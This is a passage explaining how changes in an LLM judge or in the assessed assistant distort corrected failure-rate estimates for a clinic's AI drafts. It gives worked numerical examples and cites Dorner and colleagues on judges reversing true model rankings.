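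A change in the judge does more damage, because the result can look precise and be wrong. Suppose the provider updates the model and its false alarm rate rises from 5% to 8%. If 10% of drafts still fail, the judge now flags 15.2% of all drafts. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 13.6% instead of 10%, and the clinic might spend weeks looking for a fault in an assistant that hasn't changed. PPI has the same problem if the clinic compares last month's human and judge labels and applies the gap to this month's verdicts. The same version of the judge has to grade the human sample and all the other drafts, preferably in a single run.

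The clinic also needs a new human sample when the assistant changes, even if the judge stays the same. Dorner and colleagues show that a fixed judge can reverse the true ranking of models. Suppose a judge knows the right answers to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and uses its own answers as the key. One model gets those 80 right and 5 more, and another gets the same 80 right and 15 more. On the other 20 questions, the judge marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so it gives the first model 95 and the second 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. A correction measured on the first model would subtract 10 points, which would lower the second model's score to 75 and double its error.
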